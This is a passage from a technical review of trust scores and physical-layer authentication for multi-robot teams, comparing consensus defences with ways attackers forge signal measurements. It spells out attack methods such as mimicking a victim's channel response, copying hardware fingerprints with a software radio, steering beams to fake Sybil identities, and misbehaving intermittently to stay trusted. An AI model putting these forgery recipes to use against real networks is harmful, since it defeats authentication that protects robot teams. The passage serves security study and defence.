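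The simulations had 15 legitimate robots and up to 30 malicious ones, each in range of every legitimate robot. The classical limit for this network is two malicious robots. Scores averaged 0.55 for legitimate robots and 0.45 for malicious ones. In one attack, the malicious robots always sent the most harmful value allowed. In another, they stayed close to the legitimate average and gradually pulled it to one side, which makes them harder to spot from their data. Waiting for 150 scores made the error negligible in every case, and 100 were enough to keep it small. The formula for p would require about 3,300 scores for a 1% error probability, so it is far too cautious for choosing how long to wait.

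### Discarding extreme values

Robots can also defend a consensus without measuring the channel. In the Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced algorithm (W-MSR), which LeBlanc and colleagues described in 2013, each robot assumes that at most F of its neighbours are malicious. In every round it discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

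With F = 1, this works badly in the three-robot network. C receives 2 from B and 10 from M, discards both and stays at 6. B discards the values from A and M and moves towards C, and A follows B, so all three end up at 6 instead of 3. If M sends 0 to A and 10 to C, then A and C both discard everything they receive, so they never agree.

W-MSR needs a network that is r-robust, meaning that for any two groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. A value of r = 2F + 1 is enough to handle F malicious neighbours. The example would need r = 3, but A and C have only two neighbours each. Ballotta and colleagues point out that checking this property is computationally hard for large networks. The robots also need a reliable upper limit on the number of attackers. Even in a suitable network, W-MSR guarantees only that the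 agreed value lies between the lowest and highest legitimate starting values.

Trust-based consensus needs fewer links than W-MSR and can recover the exact result, but only if the scores identify the malicious robots. If an adversary uses only its own name and so stays hidden, the averaging rule includes whatever values it sends, whereas W-MSR would at least discard the most extreme ones. The two methods fail under different conditions, so a well-connected team might benefit from using both.

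### Holding on to the initial values

A waiting period delays the task, and its best length is hard to choose because robots do not know when their misclassifications will end. They must also start averaging at the same time. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, let robots start at once but make them cautious at first:

x_i(t+1) = λ_t x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) Σ w_ij(t) x_j(t)

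The sum is the trust-based average, which includes the robot's own current value. λ_t is the weight a robot gives its initial value. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as classifications become more reliable. One example is λ_t = c e^{−γt}, where c is a constant below 1 and γ sets how fast λ_t falls. A waiting period is the special case in which λ_t is 1 until T₀ and 0 afterwards.

Suppose B wrongly trusts M in the first round and λ_0 = 0.9. B moves to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4.75, or about 2.3, instead of 4.75. The robots also keep mixing in their initial values, whose average is 3, so they gradually forget the error. The weight of a wrongly trusted message in the final result shrinks by the factor

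(1 − λ_k)(1 − λ_{k+1})(1 − λ_{k+2}) …

where k is the round in which it arrived. With c = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, a message from round 0 keeps less than a millionth of the weight it would have without this protection. One from round 20 keeps 27%, and one from round 40 keeps 84%. The protection is therefore strongest in the early rounds, when mistakes are most likely.

This caution slows agreement, because a robot that holds on to its own value cannot yet agree with the others. With γ = 0.05, λ_t halves every 14 rounds, and with γ = 0.01 it takes 69. In simulations with 50 legitimate and 10 malicious robots, Ballotta and Yemini found that staying cautious for longer worked better when scores were less informative. The error was smallest at γ = 0.05 when scores averaged 0.7 for legitimate robots and 0.3 for malicious ones, and at γ = 0.01 when they averaged 0.55 and 0.45.

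These results suggest that too slow a decline increases the error, but the 2025 analysis by Ballotta and colleagues suggests that a slower decline always reduces the final error. The findings may differ partly because the 2024 simulations stopped after 1,000 rounds, before robots with a very slow decline would have settled.

In June 2025, Ballotta and colleagues compared this protocol with a waiting period by simulating two lines of ten vehicles that merge and must agree on a speed. Each vehicle had two legitimate neighbours and two malicious ones, which always sent the maximum speed of 40. About 35% of the scores for legitimate neighbours and 40% of those for malicious ones indicated the wrong type. A run failed if the vehicles were more than 0.1 from the correct speed after 1,200 rounds.

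A waiting period almost always led to failure if it ended before the last misclassification. The researchers then matched a waiting period of 200 rounds with γ = 0.015, which gave a similar failure rate:

| Method | Average final error, all runs | Average final error, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for 200 rounds | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| Hold on to initial values, γ = 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.58 |

The gradual method failed about as often, but its failures were much milder. Its average error was already smaller at round 200, when the other vehicles were only starting to average. But the researchers found this γ by trying many values in the same simulation, and a real team would have to choose it in advance. All robots must use the same λ_t, because if each robot adapted its own, the team could miss the correct value even without an attack. The simulations assumed that every message arrived on time,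 and the researchers leave delays and lost packets to future work.

### Minimising a shared cost

Many joint tasks require robots to minimise a total cost to which each robot contributes a part that only it knows. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, extend trust-based averaging to this problem. In every round, each robot takes three steps:

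1. It averages its value with those of the neighbours it trusts.
2. It moves a small step in the direction that reduces its own cost fastest.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted range, it moves to the nearest permitted value.

They prove that the legitimate robots converge to the true optimum with probability 1, even if most robots are malicious. As in consensus, the legitimate robots must form a connected network and the scores must be right on average. The cost functions must be strongly convex, which means they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and their slopes must not change too abruptly. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1/(t + 2) meet both conditions.

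Early mistakes leave no lasting error here, unlike in plain consensus, because each robot's own cost keeps pulling the team back. In the three-robot network, let each robot's cost be half the squared distance from its initial value, so that the total cost is lowest at the average, 3. With a step size of s, the second step changes the trust-based average c to

c − s(c − x_i(0)) = s x_i(0) + (1 − s)c

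This is the protocol of Ballotta and Yemini, with the step size s in place of λ_t. Once all classifications are correct, each round multiplies the error in the robots' average by 1 − s. If the step sizes sum to infinity, the error shrinks to zero. An exponentially falling λ_t has a finite sum, so some error remains.

A slower decline is not necessarily better for a team that has to act soon, because with steps of 1/(t + 2), an early error shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Ballotta and colleagues also tried making λ_t fall as a power of time, and found that the exponential form gave a better balance between failed runs and the time needed to agree.

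### Deciding whether an event has happened

Robots may also have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a road is blocked. Cavorsi and colleagues study a problem in which each robot sends its observation to a central computer. The computer has only one trust score per robot and must decide immediately. Malicious robots may be in the majority, and the computer has no information about how they choose what to report.

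Robots can make a majority vote more reliable by excluding every robot with a score of 0. Suppose 10 legitimate robots observe an event correctly and 20 malicious ones all report the opposite. With the score accuracies given earlier, this rule leaves about 8.4 legitimate and 3.4 malicious robots on average, so the majority will usually be right. The two remaining groups would be about equal in size if malicious robots initially outnumbered legitimate ones by five to one.

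*Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots (evolved version)* (2023) presents two more careful tests. The two-stage approach uses only the scores to select which robots to trust, then decides from those robots' observations. The adversarial generalised likelihood ratio test jointly estimates which robots are trustworthy, how the malicious ones choose their reports, and whether the event happened. A robot with a borderline score can therefore lose credibility if its report fits the attackers' estimated pattern. The calculation remains manageable even when most robots are malicious and their strategy is unknown.

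## How attackers can imitate or distort the measurements

The decision rules in the previous section tolerate random errors in the scores, but they fail against an attacker that can get a high score whenever it transmits, because its accumulated trust keeps rising. An impersonator must know something about the victim's signal to reproduce its fingerprint. A Sybil attacker may need no such knowledge, because it only has to make its names look different from each other. An attacker that can copy a fingerprint could also use it under an invented name. The victim would then seem to share a transmitter with that name, and the victim's score would fall.

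### Directional antennas and received power

The transmit power cancels when receivers compare readings, but the antenna pattern does not. If G_A and G_B are the gains of the sender's antenna towards receivers A and B, in dB, then

P_A − P_B = 10 n log10(d_B/d_A) + G_A − G_B + X_A − X_B

A Sybil attacker can exploit the new terms without knowing where the receivers are. In the earlier example with three receivers, the signal for each of the malicious robot's names was 9 dB stronger at A than at B. Suppose the robot turns a directional antenna before using one of the names, and now sends 10 dB more towards B than towards A. The difference for that name becomes −1 dB, so the name seems to belong to a separate device. The Mason test avoids this problem only by assuming that attackers cannot steer a beam.

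Impersonation requires much more precision. To match the legitimate robot in that example, the malicious robot must send 12 dB more towards B, and 15 dB less towards C, than towards A. With three antennas, it can generally do this by choosing the strength and phase of each antenna's signal, because each receiver receives a different mixture of the three. But it needs to know the channel from each antenna to each receiver, as well as the legitimate robot's readings. If the receivers also transmit, the malicious robot can measure these channels, since a radio path is the same in both directions. A receiver that never transmits is therefore harder to deceive.

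### Copying a channel response

An attacker with one ordinary antenna can forge the channel response measured by a single-antenna receiver. If the attacker's channel to the receiver has gain H_a on a subcarrier and the victim's has gain H_t, the attacker multiplies its signal on that subcarrier by H_t/H_a, and the receiver measures H_t. Liu and Ning (2011) call this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks against Wireless Link Signature and Defense using Time-Synched Link Signature*.

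In the earlier example with three subcarriers, the receiver rejected message 2. Its sender could have passed as follows:

| Subcarrier | Victim's gain | Attacker's gain | Attacker multiplies by | Receiver measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 at 0° | 0.8 at 90° | 1.25 at −90° | 1.0 at 0° |
| 2 | 0.5 at 90° | 0.8 at 90° | 0.625 at 0° | 0.5 at 90° |
| 3 | 0.8 at 180° | 0.5 at 180° | 1.6 at 0° | 0.8 at 180° |

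Without noise, the distance L falls from 116 to 0. The attacker needs only rough knowledge of the gains, because an error of 10% in every gain adds less than 2 to L, and the threshold was 16.8. Without noise, the error must be about 30% for L to reach the threshold.

The victim's channel is hard for an attacker to learn because it depends on the receiver's exact position. Liu and Ning suggest hiding a sensor near the receiver. In their 2.4 GHz test, the transmitter was 6.5 metres from the receiver. A sensor 2.6 metres from the receiver recorded symbol amplitudes similar to the receiver's, but one 6.5 metres from it did not. This is weak evidence that 2.6 metres is close enough, because the test compared only average amplitudes, and the model of dense reflections predicts unrelated channels at that distance, which is about 21 wavelengths. Indoors at this frequency, the sensor may have to be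 within centimetres of the receiver.

Liu and Ning also simulated the attack on channels from a database of more than 9,300 indoor measurements. In their example, repeated measurements of the genuine link were 1.1 to 2.3 units from the reference. The attacker's own channel was 12 units away, but the forged channel was 2.1 units away, within the genuine range. The simulation assumed that the attacker knew the victim's received signal perfectly, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed. However, their software-radio experiments confirmed that the attack is a practical threat.

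*Virtual Multipath Attack and Defense for Location Distinction in Wireless Networks*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes how an attacker can hide its movements or fake them. The attacker adds delayed copies to its signal, and the receiver mistakes them for reflections. A Sybil attacker can do this without knowing anything about a victim. It can invent a different set of delayed copies for each name it uses and keep using that set, so that each name seems to have its own stable location.

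### Secret training sequences and a second antenna

Attackers can easily prepare mimicry when every packet starts with the same training sequence. Liu and Ning's defence, the time-synched link signature, combines the channel measurement with cryptographic protection and a timing check. An attacker that cannot predict the sequence can only alter and relay one it has just heard, so its version will arrive late. Liu and Ning report that the defence worked in their software-radio experiments.

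The defence needs a shared key, so it does not help a network that uses channel measurements to avoid keys. An attacker who steals the key can also generate the sequence in advance. The channel measurement can still reveal some attacks that leave the keys valid. Liu and Ning give the example of an arsonist who moves temperature sensors out of a building before setting fire to it. The sensors' keys remain valid, but their channels change.

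A second receiving antenna provides a check that needs no key. Suppose that on one subcarrier the victim's gains at the two antennas are 1.0 and 1.5, and the attacker's are 0.8 and 0.4. If the attacker multiplies its signal by 1.25, its gains become 1.0 and 0.5, which match the victim's only at the first antenna. The ratio between the attacker's two gains, which the 2015 robot system measures, is still 2. Invented echoes therefore cannot hide that several names share a transmitting antenna.

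### Hardware fingerprints are easier to copy

A hardware fingerprint is the same wherever the attacker measures it, so the attacker does not need a sensor near the receiver. In *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace*, Abanto-Leon, Bäuml and colleagues (2020) forged such fingerprints with a software-defined radio. They did not forge channel fingerprints, so their results do not show whether an attacker could copy another sender's location.

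The study identified phones by the pattern of small phase errors across their subcarriers, which distinguished five phones of the same model with 96.5% accuracy. The attacker measured its own radio's errors once, overheard a single packet from the victim, and corrected its phases by the difference. The researchers sent 1,000 packets from each of several places in an office building. At 2.4 GHz the attack worked from all of them, though less often through a reinforced concrete wall 30 centimetres thick. At 5 GHz it failed from three places because no signal reached the access point.

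The RF-Veil defence adds random phase changes that a receiver with the right key can remove. If these changes came from a simple distribution centred on zero, an eavesdropper could average 10,000 measurements, collected in about ten seconds, and recover the fingerprint to within roughly 1°. The final design uses a distribution that resists averaging.

The phase changes did not reduce throughput, because the sender applied them to the whole packet and the receiver corrected for them as it would for any channel. This suggests that an attacker can alter its apparent channel and still send readable messages.

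### What one antenna can do against an array

In a digital array, each antenna has its own radio chain, the circuits that amplify and digitise its signal, so the receiver measures the signal at each antenna separately. *Leveraging Angle of Arrival Estimation Against Impersonation Attacks in Physical Layer Authentication* (Pham, Senigagliesi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker with one antenna cannot reproduce another sender's angle of arrival (AoA) at such an array unless the attacker is in the same direction as that sender.

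The proof assumes a distant sender and a single signal path. The signal then reaches neighbouring antennas with a constant phase step, which depends only on direction. The attacker can change the strength and phase of its whole signal but not the step between antennas. If it makes the best possible choice, the share of the genuine signal's energy that it fails to match is

1 − |1 + e^{jδ} + e^{j2δ} + … + e^{j(M−1)δ}|² / M²

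where M is the number of antennas and δ is the difference between the two senders' phase steps.

If a receiver has four antennas half a wavelength apart, a genuine signal from straight ahead (0°) reaches all four in phase. An attacker's signal from 30° arrives with a 90° phase step between neighboring antennas. Its four contributions cancel when added, so the attacker cannot match any of the genuine signal's energy. From 10°, the phase step is 31° and the sum has a magnitude of 3.29 out of a possible 4, which leaves 32% of the energy unmatched. From 2°, only 1.5% is unmatched, and noise could easily hide that difference.

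An attacker whose signal arrives from nearly the same direction as the genuine one may therefore pass, even though an exact copy is impossible. Pham and colleagues simulated a two-antenna receiver with a weak signal (5 dB above the noise) and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The receiver missed fewer than one attack in a thousand only if the two directions differed by at least 11°. Receivers with more antennas could distinguish closer directions.

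The result also does not hold for an attacker at the genuine sender's mirror-image position behind a straight row of antennas, because signals from the two positions look the same to the array. It also requires the antennas to be at most half a wavelength apart, whereas Pham and colleagues require only less than a full wavelength. At three quarters of a wavelength, signals from 44.4° and −39.3° produce identical phases at every antenna.

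Reflections also cause errors. In the simulated office, a reflection was sometimes stronger than the direct signal, and detection became reliable only when the directions differed by more than about 23°. Even then, the missed-detection rate twice rose briefly to just under 2%. A transmitter can also cause direction errors on purpose. *Users are Closer than They Appear* (Ayyalasomayajula, Arun and colleagues, 2023) presents MIRAGE, a privacy tool that delays a device's direct path so that Wi-Fi access points misjudge its direction, without weakening the signal. The 2015 robot system should be less vulnerable to this because it uses the directions of all the paths, regardless of which arrives first.

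### Several coordinated transmitters

Attackers in different directions can combine their signals at the array to imitate a genuine one. Each attacker's signal arrives with its own pattern of phases across the antennas, and the attackers choose the strength and overall phase of each signal. They can reproduce the genuine signal exactly if its pattern is a weighted sum of theirs.

If an array has M antennas spaced at most half a wavelength apart, the patterns from any M different directions are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Fewer than M attackers, all away from the genuine direction, therefore cannot reproduce the genuine pattern. M attackers in different directions can, because M independent patterns can be combined to produce any signal at the M antennas. Kim, Min and Jeon (2026) prove in *On the Performance of AoA-Based Physical-Layer Authentication Under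 Multi-Source Impersonation Attacks* that an exact copy requires either one source in the genuine direction or at least M sources in distinct directions.

The table gives the smallest possible unmatched share for a genuine sender at 0° and half-wavelength spacing.

| Attackers' directions | 4 antennas | 16 antennas |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 32% | 95% |
| −10° and 10° | 3% | 91% |
| −14.5° and 14.5° | 15% | 100% |
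| −14.5°, 14.5° and 48.6° | 7% | 100% |
| −48.6°, −14.5°, 14.5° and 48.6° | 0% | 100% |

Two attackers on either side of the genuine sender can imitate it almost perfectly when the receiver has four antennas, so fewer attackers than the theorem requires can fool a small array. The same attack is useless against sixteen antennas. Kim and colleagues simulated a receiver that accepted directions within 1° of the genuine one, and also found that extra antennas made it more secure unless an attacker was in the same direction as the genuine sender.

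According to the lemma for several sources in the paper by Pham and colleagues, however, a perfect match requires every source to lie in the genuine direction. The last row of the table disproves this for four antennas. The proof in the appendix assumes equal directions before it looks for the minimum, so it shows that equal directions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Most of their simulations with several attacking antennas also placed them all in one direction, where extra antennas add no new patterns, so it is unsurprising that the number of antennas made almost no difference.

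Their practical conclusion still holds for a single compact device. Suppose the device's four antennas are spread over 30 centimetres, 10 metres from the receiver and at least 10° from the genuine sender's direction. The antennas produce such similar patterns at the receiver that the device would have to send huge signals that nearly cancel. To copy the genuine signal at four receiving antennas, one of the device's antennas would need more than ten million times the power of a genuine sender at the same distance.

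Attackers that are far apart need much less power but must coordinate very precisely. If one of the two inner attackers in the last row were 3 centimetres (a quarter of a wavelength at 2.4 GHz) farther away than planned, about half of the combined signal would no longer match the genuine direction. Kim and colleagues also assume that the attackers know the genuine direction and have no power limit, and they leave reflections for later work.

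*Misspecified Cramér–Rao Bound for AoA Estimation at a ULA* (Skaperas and Chorti, 2025) calculates the error in a receiver's angle-of-arrival (AoA) estimate when the receiver expects one genuine sender but an attacker transmits from several antennas. The attack adds error that depends on the attacker's location, its signal weights and the shape of the array, but not on the signal-to-noise ratio, so a stronger signal does not remove it. *On the Robustness of AoA as an Authentication Feature Under Spoofing* (Skaperas and Chorti, 2026) extends this analysis to formulas for the false-alarm and missed-detection rates.

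### Arrays with fewer radio chains

Cheaper receivers that use analog arrays are much easier to deceive. An analog array has a single radio chain, so it combines all its antennas into one output and finds a signal's direction by pointing a beam in different directions in turn. The attacker has to match only one number for each beam, which it can do by adjusting the strength and phase of its signal.

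Srinivasan, Senigagliesi and colleagues (2024), in *AoA-Based Physical Layer Authentication in Analog Arrays under Impersonation Attacks*, simulated an impersonation attack on a receiver with 16 antennas and 17 beams. An attacker at 45° that knew the beams, the training signal, its own direction and the genuine sender's direction made its signal appear to come from the genuine sender at 0°, with no trace at 45°. When the attacker did not know its own direction, the receiver found weak evidence for both angles, and the attack was less effective. An attack from 30° failed at any power, because the beam that pointed at the genuine sender received nothing from that angle.

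A hybrid array has several chains, but fewer than it has antennas. In *Cooperative Impersonation in Angle-Based Physical Layer Authentication*, Pourafzal, Chen and colleagues (2025) find that attackers need at least as many coordinated transmitters as the receiver has chains. Their proposition overlooks that one transmitter in the genuine direction would also be enough. A digital array has one chain per antenna, so for digital arrays their count agrees with Kim and colleagues' theorem. Pham and colleagues cite this attack but object that it needs very precise beams and has to go unnoticed.

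In simulations with two chains and two attackers, the attack's success depended on the attackers' power and their knowledge of the channels. When the receiver swept both beams around, its accuracy began to fall once the attackers' total power reached about 40 mW, while the genuine sender used 3 mW. When the receiver kept one beam pointed in the genuine sender's direction, the attackers needed about 2.5 W to defeat it completely, or 10 W if the genuine sender used 10 mW. Attackers that knew the strength of each channel but not its phase did worse. Accuracy never fell below about 75% with sweeping beams or 95% with one fixed beam, however much power they used. If half of the attempts were attacks, those figures mean that the receiver accepted up to half of the attacks with sweeping beams and up to a tenth with one fixed beam.

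The same reasoning applies to the 2015 robot system. The robot emulates a large array by turning, but it reads only two antennas at a time. Two perfectly coordinated attackers in different directions could in principle set the channel measured at each antenna for every packet, and forge any directional profile. They would have to know the robot's orientation and all four channels between themselves and the antennas for each packet as the robot turned. That seems extremely difficult, but the size of the emulated array does not make it impossible.

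### Which extra measurements help

An attacker in line with the genuine sender passes any test that checks only direction. Pham and colleagues conclude that adding received power or the channel response does not make the test more robust against this attacker. Their proof shows only that the total mismatch is at least as large as the mismatch in direction, so their conclusion depends on the attacker being able to forge the added features, as in a mimicry attack.

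This holds in their model, where the signal takes a single path. Signals from two senders in the same direction then differ only by a factor common to all the receiver's antennas, which the attacker can correct. With reflections, the gains can vary between antennas in ways that an attacker with one antenna cannot correct. This is why a metal reflector helped the 2015 system separate clients in line. An attacker who does not know the victim's channel may also fail a test of the channel response.

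Pham and colleagues also compared the features on outdoor measurements from Stuttgart, made with a 64-antenna rooftop array and a cart moving at walking speed. Combining direction with the channel response did no better than direction alone, and the channel response alone did worst. The recordings include no imitation attempts, so this comparison measures how well the features distinguish users but doesn't test their resistance to forgery.

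Time of flight, the time a signal takes to travel between sender and receiver, can help because it gives the distance between them. Pham and colleagues cite preliminary results in which direction and time of flight together identified users to within 2 metres almost perfectly, again without deliberate forgery. The difficulty of forging time of flight depends on how the receiver measures it. If the receiver sends an unpredictable request and times the reply, an attacker can appear farther away by waiting but cannot appear closer. An attacker 5 metres away could pass for a victim 10 metres away in the same direction by delaying its reply by 33 nanoseconds. An attacker 15 metres away could not pass for that victim, because it would have to reply before the request arrived.

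A large antenna array can estimate a nearby sender's distance without timing, because the sender's waves are measurably curved when they arrive. El Hassani, Senigagliesi and Chorti (2026), in *Near-Field Physical-Layer Authentication Under Impersonation Attacks*, show that an attacker with one antenna must therefore match both the direction and the distance of the genuine sender. For a row of 16 antennas about a metre long, operating at 2.18 GHz, the near-field region extends to 15.5 metres, but the effect was already weak at around 10 metres. An attacker with several antennas can still succeed if a weighted sum of the patterns they produce across the array equals the genuine sender's pattern.

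| Measurement | What forging it requires | Best-supported defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one receiver | Adjusting the transmit power, with a rough idea of the victim's reading for impersonation | Comparing power between several receivers (tested without attackers that steer a beam) |
| Power at several receivers | A directional antenna for a Sybil attack; several antennas and knowledge of every channel for impersonation | More receivers, including some that never transmit (untested) |
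| Channel response at one antenna | Control of the transmitted waveform, and the victim's channel for impersonation | A secret training sequence with a timing check (tested on software radios) |
| Hardware fingerprint | A software-defined radio and one overheard packet | Secret phase changes (tested on Wi-Fi) |
| Direction, analog array | One antenna, plus knowledge of the beams and both directions | More radio chains (simulated) |
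| Direction, hybrid array | As many coordinated transmitters as radio chains | A beam fixed on the genuine direction (simulated) |
| Direction, digital array | One transmitter in the genuine direction, or as many coordinated ones as antennas | More antennas (proved and simulated), plus time of flight against attackers in line (preliminary) |

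## Conditions under which the scores stay informative

Confidence scores can mislead a robot even if nobody forges a measurement. The rules for combining them depend on assumptions about averages, independence and behaviour, and any of these assumptions can fail in ordinary use.

### Averages on the right side of 1/2

Yemini and colleagues describe α as the probability that a neighbour is trustworthy, but their running sum works as long as each neighbour's average is on the correct side of 1/2. An attacker can have an average on the wrong side if it forges its measurements, or if it uses only its own name and true position. Every legitimate neighbour's average can also be on the wrong side at once. For example, in the 2015 robot system, with an error of 2° in reported positions, a compass that is off by 6° would lower a perfectly placed client's honesty score from 1 to 0.32. The server would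 then reject legitimate clients all around it. Measuring a transmitter at a known position would reveal the compass error.

An overall average can also hide a type of attack that the detector handles badly. Mir's classifier, for example, missed about a third of the attacks in which both transmitters moved. Engineers should check a separate average for each type of attack they expect.

### Scores that repeat the same measurement

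Two packets sent within the coherence time pass through nearly the same channel, so a reflection that lowers the first packet's score will probably lower the second's too. In the extreme case, where nothing moves and there is little noise, 1,000 scores provide hardly more evidence than one. The robot would still be wrong about one time in six at the error rates Cavorsi and colleagues measured.

Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of ρ, scores two apart have ρ², and so on. Then n scores estimate the average about as well as

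n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. For 26 scores with ρ = 0.9, this gives 1.4. The formula is an approximation for long sequences, and an exact calculation gives 2.1. Hoeffding's bound put the error below 1% after 26 independent scores at d = 0.3, but for one or two scores it is 84% or 70%, which is no useful guarantee. The robot would need nearly 500 of the correlated scores to match 26 independent ones.

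Sending packets faster does not produce independent scores any sooner. In the indoor Wi-Fi model used earlier, a 2.4 GHz channel loses most of its correlation within about a tenth of a second at walking pace. If the scores lose correlation at the same rate, the robot gets roughly one independent score every 0.12 seconds, so 26 take about three seconds. Scores based on direction may take much longer to become independent, because a client in line with an attacker stays in line until one of them has moved some distance. The remedy is to spread the measurements over time and, if possible, over several positions or receivers.

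### Attackers that misbehave only sometimes

The fixed threshold of 1/2 also assumes that a malicious neighbour misbehaves in every message. Suppose scores average 0.7 for honest transmissions and 0.3 for malicious ones. An attacker that misbehaves in 30% of its messages then averages 0.58, so its accumulated trust keeps rising while it continues to attack. A robot whose faulty sensor sometimes gives it a false position can produce the same pattern.

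To catch such neighbours, Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, compare neighbours with each other. Each robot takes three steps:

1. It adds up the scores of each neighbour.
2. It finds the neighbour with the highest sum.
3. It trusts every neighbour whose sum is no more than ξ_t below the highest.

The permitted gap is ξ_t = ξ(t + 1)^γ, where ξ is a positive constant and γ is between 0.5 and 1. The sums of two legitimate neighbours drift apart by chance, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of messages, while the gap between a legitimate neighbour and an attacker grows in proportion to the number of messages. Because the permitted gap grows at a rate between these two, it will eventually separate attackers from legitimate neighbours, even if the robot does not know how often the attacker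 misbehaves.

Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, extend this method to attackers that coordinate and change their attack rates according to what they have done before. They use a smaller gap,

ξ_t = √((1 + ε)(t + 1) ln(t + 1))

where ε is a small positive constant. The table shows when an attacker's expected sum falls below this limit, using the same averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and the ε of 0.005 from their simulations.

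| Share of messages that are malicious | Average score | Fixed threshold of 1/2 | Messages until the expected gap exceeds ξ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | rejects | 19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | never settles | about 120 |
| 30% | 0.58 | trusts | about 420 |
| 10% | 0.66 | trusts | about 5,400 |

According to the theorem, misclassifications eventually stop and the legitimate robots reach agreement with probability 1, provided that attacks do not become rare too quickly. The theorem covers an attack rate that falls in proportion to 1/t^c if c is below 1/2.

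The proof loses a factor of 2 in an exponent. With ε = 0.005, its bound on the probability of wrongly rejecting a legitimate neighbour shrinks only about as fast as 1/√t. These bounds sum to infinity, so they do not show that the errors stop. Multiplying the threshold by √2 fixes this step. Assuming that different neighbours' scores are independent also fixes it, because that gives a tighter bound. The 2024 threshold grows faster, so it avoids this problem.

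An attacker that reduces its attack rate faster than the theorem allows could stay trusted indefinitely. If the rate fell as 1/t^0.6, it would attack about 98 times in the first 10,000 messages. Its sum would be about 39 below a legitimate neighbour's on average, well within the permitted gap of 304. The number of attacks would still grow without limit, so in principle the attacker could very slowly pull a consensus all the way to its own value.

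The simulations had 20 legitimate robots and 30 malicious ones, with the averages used above. Some attackers misbehaved constantly, some half the time, and others at changing rates. The robots identified the constant attackers after about 20 rounds, and almost all errors had stopped by round 200. Attackers that took longer to detect moved the agreed value further. At these settings, the paper's bound on this shift is millions of times larger than the range of permitted values.

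Comparing neighbours adds two requirements. Every robot needs at least one legitimate neighbour, because it always trusts the neighbour with the highest sum. All legitimate neighbours must also have the same average score. If one averages 0.8 and another averages 0.65 because it stands behind a metal cabinet, the expected gap between their sums exceeds ξ_t after about 250 messages. The robot would then reject the second neighbour, which the fixed threshold would have kept. An error that lowers every neighbour's scores equally does no harm. Akgün and colleagues allow one attack to depend on earlier ones, but they still assume that the scores are independent once the attack decisions are known, so their method does not solve the problem of repeated measurements within a coherence time.

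Both papers assume that a legitimate robot stays legitimate. If someone hijacks a robot after 1,000 honest messages, and its scores then average 0.3 instead of 0.7, it would take another 1,000 messages to use up its accumulated trust under the fixed threshold. The comparison rule would reject it after about 235. A robot can react faster by using only recent scores. The delivery system in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, for example, averages the last 67 location scores. With a threshold of 1/2, an average of that length would expose the hijacked robot after about 34 messages. But the evidence never exceeds 67 scores, so occasional errors continue indefinitely.

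### Enrolment and new places

Each time a receiver repeats enrolment after a move, an attacker gets another chance to supply the reference fingerprint. A receiver that only checks whether two names come from the same transmitter avoids this risk because it needs no stored fingerprint.

Thresholds can also fail in a new place. In the earlier example with three subcarriers, the receiver set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. If the noise power in another room were twice as high and the receiver kept its settings, it would reject 21% of genuine messages. With 52 subcarriers, it would reject more than 99%, because the extra noise adds up across them. Remeasuring the noise would correct this error, but the receiver would need messages known to be genuine.

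Zhang and colleagues say that authentication based on location-specific channel measurements depends heavily on the scenario. They cite an alternative that uses patterns in how a channel changes over time and can work in places where nobody has calibrated the system.

Measurements of how much worse a detector performs in another room or on another day would be more useful than such warnings, but several of the main experiments tested each detector only where the researchers had set it up. The best evidence that detectors can transfer is the success of the 2025 Wi-Fi network trained only on simulated channels. However, that network compared consecutive packets, so its success is weak evidence of how well fingerprints stored for days would work.

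### How often an alarm is right

Even if the error rates stay the same, most alarms are false when forgeries are rare. For stationary attackers, the 2015 robot system had a 96.3% detection rate and a 3.0% false alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 identities are forged, these rates produce about 96 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms are correct.

The same alarm is much more reliable during a Sybil attack. If nine legitimate clients share a room with an attacker that uses seven names, about 96% of alarms are correct. Most false alarms therefore come from periods when there is little or nothing to detect.

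Waiting for a second alarm makes detection much more reliable if the two alarms are independent. With 1% of identities forged, about 91% of double alarms would be correct. But if a legitimate client triggers the first alarm because it is in line with another robot, it will probably trigger the second too.

A robot that adds up log-likelihood ratios can include the base rate as a starting value. If 99% of identities are genuine, the odds that an identity is genuine start at 99 to 1. With the rounded scores that Cavorsi and colleagues measured, the robot must receive three more 0s than 1s before those odds fall to about even.

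### True position, false report

A channel score cannot show whether a message is true, so robots need other evidence to detect false data. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that broadcast their true positions but report nonexistent objects and omit some real ones. To detect these robots, the researchers compare what different robots observe.

If a robot reports a box and another robot with the same spot in view also reports it, the two support each other. If the second robot does not report the box, they contradict each other. The system draws these relations as a graph around each robot, and a neural network uses the graph to give the robot and each object an evidence score s between 0 and 1. It then accumulates the scores as

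trust = (1 + sum of s) / (2 + number of scores)

A robot has a trust value of 0.5 before the system has any evidence about it, and ten scores of 0.9 raise that value to 0.83. The system trusts robots whose value is 0.5 or above.

| Simulation | Legitimate share of all robots | Legitimate share of trusted robots | Legitimate robots trusted | Real share of accepted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attackers | 85.1% | 86.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
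| Aggressive attackers | 85.1% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
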